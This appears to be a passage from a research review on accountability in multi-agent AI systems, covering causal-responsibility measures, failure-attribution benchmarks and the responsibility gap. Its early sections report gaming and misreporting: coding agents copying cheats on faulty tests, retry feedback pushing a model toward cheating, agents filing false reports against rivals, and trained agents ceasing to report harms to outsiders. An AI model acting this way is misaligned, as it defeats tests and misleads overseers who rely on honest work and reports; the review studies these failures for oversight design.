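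*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes the bribery game, an experiment with 274 people in Canada. When leaders could take bribes, contributions fell by 25 percent. The experimenters varied how much the pool paid and how heavily leaders could punish. Leaders with more power to punish had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe.

Full disclosure helped people in three of the four combinations of pool payout and leader strength. It recovered almost nine tenths of the lost contributions when the pool paid little and leaders were strong, and somewhat more than half when the pool paid well. It made no difference when the pool paid little and leaders were weak. In that setting, revealing only the leader's own contribution made matters worse, because members learned that leaders contributed little too.

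Muthukrishna explains that people learn from disclosure what others are doing, but not what they ought to do. If contributing pays poorly and the leader cannot punish much, bribery is the most profitable choice, and disclosure only helps people learn how much to offer.

Disclosure therefore helped people more than it helped the language models, but the two games differ in several ways. The human groups had a new leader every round, chosen at random, and the history did not identify members. The language models had one leader for all 15 rounds and could see which player had done what, so they could learn exactly how that leader treated bribes. Human leaders also had to choose between accepting a member's bribe and punishing that member. Baltaji and Varshney also varied the leader's power and the pool's returns, but their published comparisons average over both, so it is unclear whether disclosure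 helped the models in the settings where it helped people.

### How cheating spreads through shared work

Agents that build on one another's work can see what the others did, even if nobody intended to disclose it. If an automatic check marks some of that work as accepted, they also see what the system rewards. Vaid ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 coding agents in total. The system automatically labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty. Agents that saw an accepted cheat nearly always cheated too.

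To test how much the label mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 percent still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat with the reviewer's verdict, 59 also cheated.

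Agents seem to treat a visible cheat as both permission and a method. The effect of the label suggests that they treat it as permission, as does a measurement inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (reading an explicit statement that cheating is allowed), agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat with no label scored 0.35. But a rejected cheat also shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which would explain why so many copied one. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

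The same pattern appeared in larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents never did. On the first problem, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads also depends on the task.

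Seeing honest work fail repeatedly can encourage agents to cheat. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14 percent of the time, while agents that saw an empty record never cheated.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when cheating will grow or fade as agents learn from earlier work. Suppose each new agent reads $k$ programs that passed the tests, and a small share $x$ of those in circulation are cheats. An agent then has a chance of about $kx$ of reading one. If $\theta$ is the probability that it successfully copies a single cheat, and $u$ is the probability that it solves the problem honestly when it sees no cheat, the share of cheats among the next set of passing programs is roughly

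$$x' \approx \mathcal{R}\,x, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta}{u}$$

Cheating grows if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.06$, an agent that solves 60 percent of problems honestly has $\mathcal{R} = 0.5$, so cheating halves with each step. If the problems are harder and it solves only 20 percent, $\mathcal{R}$ rises to 1.5. The agent is no more willing to cheat, but there are fewer honest programs to read, so each cheat is read more often. The formula assumes that agents read a random selection of passing programs and never cheat without an example.

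Hu and colleagues trained small open models that learned to cheat, then showed programs written by those models to other models. After reading three to ten programs from the more contagious of two source models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52 to 85 percent of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1 percent. But when the evaluator told GPT-5.5 that its first attempt had failed and let it try again, it cheated in up to 30 percent of those cases. Feedback meant to help an agent correct its work can therefore push it towards a cheat it had ignored at first.

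Automated managers can also end up rewarding cheating. Hu and colleagues had language models assign tasks to coding agents based on their past work and test results. Several of the models gave more work to a cheating agent than to an honest version of the same agent. When agents share their code, the cheater's extra work also gives the other agents more examples of cheating to read.

A teammate's words appear to have less influence than its code. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. The cheating rate was 66.2 percent when a scripted fourth agent announced that it had cheated, 55.7 percent when it announced that it had reported the problem, and 62.9 percent when it kept silent. Each agent had a different task, so none could copy a solution. Ozer and colleagues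 found that a peer influenced only models that had not already decided whether to cheat, and these averages include both kinds of model.

In one experiment, agents were forbidden to discuss their tasks, and researchers told half of the teams that a human auditor would read their chat. The researchers expected these teams to break the rule less often, but such discussion doubled. One possible reason is that some agents were writing for the auditor.

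### Warnings and whistleblowing

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Paglieri, Cross and colleagues studied how both cheating and warnings spread within groups of research agents. According to Baltaji and Varshney, open communication channels allowed cheating to spread, but also let honest agents detect fraud, organise resistance and enforce norms. Vaid adds that some agents reported a cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it.

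Vaid's experiments suggest that such reports need to come early. In teams with one cheater and no labels on the work, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 did after a second warning. A single warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82 percent of agents still cheating. In the 256-agent networks, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds with warnings from the honest agents, compared with 30 percent without them.

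Where a message appeared also mattered. A message in the team chat worked, but a note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record had almost no effect.

Telling teammates about a problem is different from telling a person outside the group. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to run small organisations, with one agent as chief executive and up to eight specialists. All the agents had the same weights and shared one reward for the organisation's results. The researchers then tested them in three situations that called for reporting something to humans. The agents kept refusing harmful requests throughout training. None took control away from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 percent of those asked to sign a falsified safety report refused.

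However, as training went on, agents became less likely to report the takeover and the cyberattack to outsiders. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, although their experiments do not establish the cause. If they are right, agents can lose a habit that an overseer depends on if the overseer does not reward it. A test that checked only for harmful acts would not have detected the decline.

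### When agents can report one another

Once reports have consequences, agents may use them against their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that competed to promote products on social media, to provide the more popular chatbot or to catch fish from a shared lake. Half the agents in each simulation were likely to break the norms. In some simulations, these agents were told to win at all costs or to misuse the reporting system. In others, Ye and Steinhardt had trained them on unrelated bad examples, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code.

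In the simplest system, any report removed the agent it named. In the social media and chatbot simulations, agents trained on bad examples filed many false reports without being taught to, so the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent mostly told the truth. Whether agents reported truthfully depended partly on what they had to gain. An agent that wants attention benefits from removing any competitor, while an agent that fishes benefits most from removing those that take too much.

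Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports in 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. A score of 1 means a system was no better than chance at removing agents that broke the norms while sparing the rest.

| How the system handles a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the target at once | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Remove the target only if a small model confirms the violation | 0.92 | 5.07 |
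| As above, but remove the reporter if the check fails | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's record before checking | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing the authors of false reports worked very well against agents that filed many of them. It worked badly when false reports were mostly honest mistakes, because it removed well-meaning agents too. The last system in the table never removes an agent for a false report, and only gives its later reports less weight. The reporter's reputation is

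$$q = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k\,(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

where $v$ is the number of reports that the checker confirmed, $f$ is the number it rejected and $k$ sets the severity of the penalty. Every agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and a check takes place once that score reaches 2/3.

Suppose an agent files one false report for every true one. If both kinds counted equally, its reputation would be 0.56 after three of each and 0.52 after ten of each, so it could misuse the system indefinitely. With growing penalties and $k = 3$, its reputation would be 0.21 after three of each and 0.07 after ten of each. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but it would take four from agents with a reputation of 0.21.

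This system ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, but it was often not the best. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it when a designer does not know what kind of misuse to expect. Their simulations divide agents into good and bad, and they did not test what happens if a clever agent tries to mislead the checking model.

### When visibility and sanctions support cooperation

Visible enforcement can support cooperation if it makes cooperating the better choice. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* proposes that sanctioning institutions help partly because agents can see whether one is present, and can cooperate if it is and hold back if it is not. This is consistent with the human bribery game, where full disclosure recovered the most when leaders could punish heavily. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, by contrast, members could see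 that the enforcer could be bribed.

An enforcer should therefore not profit from leniency, but paying it to be strict may not work either. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports experiments in which people who were punished contributed less to others afterwards if the punisher was paid for it. Alam and Rai argue that payment makes it unclear whether a punishment expresses disapproval or greed. The groups did not realise this and chose to pay for severe punishment that left them worse off.

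Sanctions also have to do more good than harm. In the bribery game with $\rho = 0.5$, each point that a member contributes adds 1.5 points to the group's total. A fine of 7.7 points therefore benefits the group only if it leads players to contribute at least 5 more points later. The scripted free rider never changed its behaviour, so fining it could help only by deterring the others. In most conditions, Claude Haiku leaders responded to the free rider with heavier fines, which reduced the group's earnings further.

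*Punishment*, a review of research mostly on people and other animals, reports that people who contribute little sometimes respond to light but not harsh punishment, and in early but not later rounds. They are also less likely to cooperate after a punishment if they can see other players' earnings rather than those players' contributions. This suggests that an overseer could choose what to publish, for instance contributions but not the profits of free riding. Baltaji and Varshney disclosed contributions, offers and fines together, so they could not tell which disclosure caused the losses, and they propose testing more selective disclosure.

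Disclosure also has more effect when the agents that see a problem can act on it. Members in the bribery game could watch their leader take bribes but had no way to replace it. Baltaji and Varshney cite a study by Seyedin and colleagues in which agents elected their leaders, and full disclosure of the group's results led the leaders to keep their promises.

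## Working out which agent caused a harm

An overseer who fines or removes an agent should first know whether that agent caused the harm. A log can show what each agent did and in what order, but causal responsibility also depends on what would have happened if some agents had acted differently, which researchers call a counterfactual. Researchers have used counterfactuals to define several measures of responsibility, which can give different results for the same event.

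### Four measures of causal responsibility

The but-for test, a basic test of causation in law, asks whether the harm would have happened without the action. Let $Y$ be 1 if the agents' actions lead to harm and 0 if they don't. Agent $i$'s action $a_i$ is a but-for cause if

$$Y(a_i, a_{-i}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Y(a_i', a_{-i}) = 0$$

where $a_i'$ is something else the agent could have done and $a_{-i}$ is what the other agents did.

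The test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), give the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Changing any one vote would leave the result the same, so no vote is a but-for cause. Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation avoids this by testing each action under a contingency $w$, a hypothetical change to what some of the others did. The action is a cause if

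$$Y(a_i, w) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Y(a_i', w) = 0$$

When a candidate wins 11 to 0, each vote is a cause of the win, because it would have been decisive if five of the other ten voters had chosen the opponent and made the result 6 to 5.

A further condition rules out actions that never took effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw is a cause, because the bottle would have survived without it if Billy had not thrown either. To test Billy's throw, an investigator imagines that Billy threw and Suzy did not. For his throw to count as a cause, the bottle must still shatter when the investigator holds fixed any of the events that actually followed it, including the fact that his rock hit nothing. If neither rock hits the bottle, it doesn't shatter, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

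Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility turns this yes-or-no definition into a number:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of changes to the others' actions that would make this action decisive. An action that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. A winning voter's degree of responsibility is 1 in a 6–5 election and 1/6 in an 11–0 election.

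The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total among the members of a group. If $v(S)$ is the harm that a set of agents $S$ would cause without the rest, agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and that each is responsible for the harm its arrival adds. The Shapley value is the average over every possible order. The shares always add up to the total harm, whereas degrees of responsibility can add up to more or less than 1.

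The Shapley value depends only on $v$, the function that assigns an outcome to each group of agents, so it can't reflect anything that $v$ leaves out. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's arrives. Because either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, the Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to Billy, even though his rock never hit.

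### The measures applied to a shared resource

Suppose that a resource can supply 100 units, that any overdraft counts as harm, and that each agent could have asked for nothing instead.

| Requests | But-for causes | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50, 10 | The first two | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 60, 30, 30 | All three | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 110, 110 | Neither | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

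With requests of 60, 50 and 10, the first two agents overdraw the resource by themselves. Whatever order the agents arrive in, the overdraft begins when the second of these two joins, so the two share all the responsibility. With requests of 60, 30 and 30, no two agents together ask for more than 90. All three are needed to overdraw the resource, so each gets a third of the responsibility, although one asked for twice as much as each of the others.

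If the two requests are for 110 each, removing either one still leaves an overdraft, so under the but-for test neither agent is a cause. A version of the test that allows sets of actions would count the two requests together as a cause. Each request becomes decisive once the other is removed, so $k$ is 1 and each agent's degree of responsibility is one half.

These results depend on how the investigator defines the harm. In the first row, if $v$ measures the size of the overdraft instead of whether it happened, the third agent's Shapley share rises from zero to one sixth, because its 10 units raise the overdraft from the 10 units the others would have caused to 20.

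The result also depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. If the agents in the first row could have asked for any amount, the third agent becomes a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, and its degree of responsibility rises from zero to one half. This is because, had the first agent asked for 50, the total would have been 110 with the third agent's request and 100 without it. Similarly, when ten agents ask for 11 units each, every agent is a but-for cause if the alternative is asking for nothing, which brings the total down to 99, but none is if the alternative is asking for 10, which leaves the total at 109.

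None of the four measures defines a fair request, but a norm can. Suppose a rule caps each agent at 33 units, and the investigator asks what would have happened if every agent had kept to the cap. If the agents requested 60, 30 and 30 units, only the first broke the rule. The total would have been 93 if it had complied, so under this test the first agent is the only cause.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected to bear, given what it knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an agent that asks for 60 units might reasonably believe there is only a 10 percent chance that the others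 will ask for more than 40. If they do and the resource is overdrawn, the agent is fully responsible, but its degree of blame is only 0.1.

The degree of responsibility also matches human judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which this measure was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how people assign responsibility within groups.

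### Blame for a series of decisions

One request at one moment is an easy case. Agents usually act many times, and each action changes the situation for later ones. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, therefore assign blame for whole policies. If $J$ is the group's expected total reward, they define

$$v(S) = J(\pi_S^*, \pi_{-S}) - J(\pi)$$

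where $\pi$ is how the agents actually behave and $\pi_S^*$ is the best that the agents in $S$ could do while the rest behave as before. The Shapley value then divides the whole gap between actual and ideal performance.

A simpler method assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made by itself. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested both methods on four agents that choose between an upper and a lower path. At each step, the team gains 1 point if enough agents take the lower path and loses 1 otherwise. All four always take the upper path. If one agent on the lower path is enough, any of them could have raised the team's score by 2 points, so the simpler method assigns a total of 8 points of blame for a shortfall of 2. If two or more are needed, no agent could have improved the score alone, and the simpler method assigns no blame. The Shapley value assigns each agent half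 a point of blame in every case, so it can assign responsibility for failures of coordination, as it did for the two requests of 110.

However, using the Shapley value can penalize an agent for improving. Suppose one robot should bring parcels to a dock and another should load them. The team earns 10 if both do their jobs, but the first robot never brings any parcels. If the second robot waits at the dock, the team earns 0. If it fetches parcels itself, the team earns 4 whatever the first robot does.

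The second robot's blame is the average of how much it alone could improve the result and how far short of 10 the team would fall if only the first robot improved. If the second robot waits, these numbers are 4 and 0, so its blame is 2. If it fetches parcels, they are 0 and 6, so its blame rises to 3, even though the team does better. An agent that learned to avoid blame would therefore go back to waiting.

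Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. No method can meet all four of the following conditions:

- It assigns exactly the total loss.
- It treats agents with equal contributions equally.
- It assigns nothing to agents that make no difference.
- It never increases an agent's blame for adopting a better policy.

They propose a compromise that meets a weaker version of the last condition but leaves some of the loss unassigned.

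Investigators also have to estimate policies from incomplete records. In the simulations, using a single best estimate typically gave an agent more blame than it deserved, and the error grew as the records became less certain. A more cautious method is to assign each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. This never overstates an agent's blame, but it leaves more of the loss unassigned as the evidence gets weaker.

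### Agents that react to one another

Changing one action in a counterfactual may also change what other agents do next. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how this leads to wrong results under the standard definitions of causality. In one example, an assassin poisons a glass of water and would have tried again later if the water had still been clean. Preventing only the first attempt would not have saved the victim. Under the but-for test, both the poisoning and the later decision not to poison the glass again therefore count as causes, although the second did no harm.

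In another example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and chooses the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. But a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition lets an investigator change the bodyguard's choice while keeping the assassin's fixed. An antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death.

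Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition starts with the smallest set of changes to the agents' actions that would have prevented the outcome. A changed action counts as a cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when it acted. Otherwise, it is part of the contingency. Under this definition, the first poisoning is the only cause in the first example, and the bodyguard is not a cause in the second.

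They also close a loophole that gives a more determined agent a lower degree of responsibility. An assassin who would try only once scores 1, but one who would try again scores 1/2, because the investigator has to change a second action to save the victim. Their revised measure ignores such backup attempts by the same agent and gives both assassins a score of 1.

In simulated card games where a team of two agents took 12 actions, the later Halpern–Pearl definition of causation wrongly counted at least two actions as causes in most games, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least three. In the worst cases, correcting these errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50 to 112 percent, depending on the measure. Even a five-round game that ended in a draw had 19 minimal sets of changes that would have turned the draw into a win.

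Later work splits the effect of one action among the agents that reacted to it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. The AI recommends each treatment and the clinician can override it. In one failed case, they estimated that overriding the AI at step 10 would have saved the patient with a probability of 82 percent. They divided this into two parts:

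$$0.82 \approx 0.374 + 0.446$$

The first part comes from the different decisions the clinician and the AI would have made afterwards, and the rest comes from the treatment's effect on the patient's condition. The Shapley value then divides the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI, with more going to the AI. If the clinician could not have been expected to predict the AI's responses, the clinician would bear 73.5 percent of the blame for the step 10 decision instead of all of it.

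The Shapley value is useful here because effects that pass through different agents overlap. When Triantafyllou and colleagues measured the clinician's and the AI's effects separately, their sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95 percent. But larger groups require much more computation, because calculating the value means comparing every possible subset of agents. Ten agents have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion.

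Logs may also not show whether a different choice would have prevented a harm, and more computing power cannot solve this problem. Suppose an agent can send a job to server A or server B, each of which fails half the time. The agent chose A and the job failed. If the servers always fail together, choosing B would have made no difference. If B fails only when A works, choosing B would have saved the job. A log with one choice per job looks the same in both cases. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such possibilities by making an assumption about how chance operates, and acknowledge that assumptions like this often fail in practice.

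Harm is harder to trace to one agent when the agents learn. In the sepsis model, the clinician and the AI respond to new situations using fixed rules. If agents update their rules after every task, an investigator who considers what would have happened if one early action had been different also has to work out what every agent would have learned afterwards.

### Why prediction is not enough

It is tempting to skip counterfactuals and look for patterns in the logs. A common test, Granger causality, asks whether one series of events helps to predict another. Agent 3's requests pass the test as a cause of agent 7's if

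$$P(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}}, x_{\text{past}}) \neq P(y_t \mid y_{\text{past}})$$

where $x$ is agent 3's activity and $y$ is agent 7's. Suppose both agents ask for more electricity when the price falls, but agent 3 checks the price a minute earlier. Its requests will predict agent 7's very well, yet blocking them would not change what agent 7 does. To find a cause, an investigator needs to know $P(y_t \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y_t$ when someone sets agent 3's activity instead of just observing it.

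A cause can also fail to predict its effect. If one agent always cuts its use by exactly as much as another increases its own, the total stays the same, and the second agent's requests don't help predict it. But those requests could cause an overdraft if the first agent stopped compensating. Path-based responsibility scores, such as Alqithami's, are therefore causal only if each link in the path is causal.

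*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) adapts a method from software debugging that scores how suspicious an action is by how it appears across repeated runs of the same task. The method outperformed 12 others on a benchmark of failed agent teams, so these patterns can help narrow a search. But an agent that a team calls only after something has gone wrong would also appear mostly in failed runs, even if it did not cause the failures.

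A stronger test is to change the suspected action and run the system again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody should blame a failure on an agent's history without such a test. *AgenTracer* used such replays and deliberately inserted errors to label failed runs and then train a small model to trace failures.

One rerun proves little because language models behave differently each time. If a team succeeds on 30 percent of its attempts without a correction, a single success with one could easily be luck. Six successes in 20 reruns without the correction and 14 in 20 with it would be much better evidence.

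### Tests on teams of language models

Replays take a lot of compute, so developers would like a language model to read the log of a failed run and find the error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Step accuracy is how often the model picks that step. Agent accuracy is how often it picks a step taken by the right agent, and is usually higher because an agent may act many times in one run.

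Most of this research builds on Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by automatically generated and hand-built teams of agents. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2 percent for identifying the step that caused it. Accuracy in identifying the agent has since reached about 77 percent. The method that achieved this identified the step with 52 percent accuracy for automatically generated teams, but only 29 percent for hand-built ones.

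Newer models alone do not solve the problem. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and a Qwen3.5 model checked logs one step at a time and found the right step in 11 to 32 percent of cases on Who&When and one other benchmark. A similar baseline in *DeFA* (2026) found the exact step in 27.2 percent of the Who&When runs and came within three steps of it in 60.9 percent. Getting that close could save a developer a lot of reading, but the baseline named the right agent in only 46.7 percent of runs, which is too unreliable to justify penalising an agent.

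The method in *BLADE* (2026) has one of the best average accuracies across several kinds of failure. Over five sets of runs, it correctly identified the responsible agent an average of 66.8 percent of the time and the responsible step 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.0 and 52.0 percent for the strongest competing methods. An overseer who removed whichever agent BLADE identified would still remove the wrong one about a third of the time.

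Human labels may be wrong, so some benchmarks create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run up to some step, inserts an error and lets the run continue. Each of its 12,326 failed runs would therefore have succeeded without the error.

However, inserted errors can leave clues that real ones do not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that processed the reasoning in each step separately, so it could not compare a step with earlier ones. It still found the faulty step in 95 to 100 percent of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the whole log and found the faulty step in 56 to 59 percent of runs from the one system where Xu and Gao tested them.

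In that system, the written reasoning almost always stopped right after the inserted error. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100 percent, but they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while the untrained models' accuracy fell by at most 9.

A different benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with failures that agents produced naturally. GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier both scored 50.3 percent overall, but the classifier found 65.7 percent of the inserted errors and only 20.0 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 and 54.5 percent. A method's results on inserted errors may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on the failures an overseer has to investigate.

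Scoring rules can also hide false accusations. The Aegis benchmark tests how well models identify which agents in a conversation were at fault, and gives partial credit for naming some of them. A strategy of blaming every agent scored 49.2 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0. When only an exactly correct list counted, blaming everyone scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7. A system for penalising agents needs the stricter rule, because each extra name is a false accusation.

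### Harm without a faulty step

All these benchmarks assume that some step or agent was at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that real failures often have several plausible explanations, and that language models do better when the scoring allows for this. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and system design did as much harm as individual errors. *RecordRoute* (2026) lists newer methods that mark a region of the log likely to contain the error instead of naming one step. But there may be no such region if the harm built up gradually as the agents adapted to one another.

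Suppose the ten agents that share 100 units each raise their request from 8 to 11, one unit at a time, so the total rises from 80 to 110 in 30 small increases. Undoing any one increase leaves the total at 109, still above 100, so none is a but-for cause. Each increase has a degree of responsibility of 1/10, because nine others would have to be undone before undoing it made a difference. Each also has a Shapley share of 1/30. These numbers are correct, but they give an investigator no reason to suspect one agent more than another.

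Looking for the earliest error does not help either. The twenty-first increase took the total over the limit, from 100 to 101, but it was no different from the twenty before it. If the agent that made it had held back, another agent's next increase would have crossed the limit.

Judging each agent's whole history gives a similar result. If one agent had stayed at 8 units and the others had behaved the same, the total would still have been 107. Three others would also have had to stay at 8 to prevent the overdraft, which makes each agent's degree of responsibility 1/4. But this assumes the remaining agents would not have reacted. Since each extra unit still benefits the agent that takes it, they might have kept raising their requests until the total passed 100 anyway.

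An investigator can still look for the cause in the conditions under which the agents learned. In the apple experiment by Perolat and colleagues, only the agents that trained together wiped out the stock. The comparison shows that learning together caused the collapse, but does not identify one agent as responsible.

Controlled experiments can also estimate how much a condition contributed. Vaid's agents, for example, cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat and 4 percent after seeing only honest work. If seeing a cheat never discouraged an agent from cheating, then

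$$\frac{0.94 - 0.04}{0.94} \approx 0.96$$

so about 96 percent of the cheaters in the first group would not have cheated if they had seen only honest work. The calculation does not reveal which individual agents those were.

For the ten agents, the but-for test works if the investigator applies it to the rules instead of the requests. An enforced cap of 10 units per agent would have kept the total from exceeding 100, so people's choice not to impose one was a but-for cause of the overdraft. People also chose to let all ten agents keep learning, which was another but-for cause because the total would have stayed at 80 if the agents' behaviour had been frozen. If one company runs all the agents, it can rerun the system with a cap and check. When the agents belong to several companies, Reid and colleagues point out, failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls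 can reach. Then there may be nobody who could have imposed the cap or who can now run the test.

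## Deciding which person or organisation must answer

Even when the cause of a harm is known, nobody is obliged to explain it or put it right unless they are accountable for it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must justify its conduct to the forum, which can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

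Bovens wrote about public officials in Europe, but his definition of accountability also fits companies. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The consequences can be a fine, a forced resignation or bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but a parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings. Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, the actor is only volunteering information. Publishing a log is not accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it.

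Suppose investigators prove that agent 7 caused an overdraft. They still need to identify an actor, the person or organisation that must answer for it, because agent 7 owes nobody an explanation and has nothing to lose. They also need a forum, a body with the authority to question agent 7's owner. The forum needs a standard for judging the owner, such as whether a careful owner would have capped requests, and a penalty it can impose. An overseer could switch agent 7 off, but its owner could start a copy the next day without explaining anything.

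### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns, there may be no one who can justly answer for it. With ordinary products, the instructions divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

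Matthias then describes a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own program since it left the factory. The argument has three premises:

1. A machine that learns in use becomes unpredictable, because its behaviour depends on experiences that its makers never saw.
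2. People who cannot predict what a machine will do cannot control it.
3. People are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

It follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines do. Matthias thinks society will not stop using them, so it has to deal with this gap in responsibility.

A learning machine's individual acts are indeed unpredictable. Nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting its weights directly. Matthias also regards some errors as unavoidable, because a machine that learns in use does so by trial and error.

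However, people can often foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the act that causes it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that the law of negligence usually requires only this. They argue that because agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, anyone who deploys an agent should expect that it might do the same. In *Position* (2024), Pan, Swaroop and colleagues propose using research on agents' autonomy, complexity and adaptability to work out which harms are foreseeable.

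Matthias anticipated part of this reply, writing that knowing 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. But a duty to take care does not require a guarantee. Suppose 3 percent of lifts strand someone each year, at a cost of $10,000 each time. The expected loss is $300 per lift per year. If a $100 alarm would prevent this loss, an owner who does not install one is careless, even though nobody could have predicted which lift would fail. This reply is weaker when the harm is of a new kind, or when the lifts keep learning and last year's 3 percent no longer holds.

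People can sometimes control agents even when they cannot predict what the agents will do. A cap of 10 units per agent works whatever the agents learn to ask for. A cap or a spending limit also works without an expert watching the machine, so it avoids Matthias's objection that people cannot supervise a machine that is faster or better informed than they are. That objection applies to a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without specialists, which would be pointless if a specialist had to check every result.

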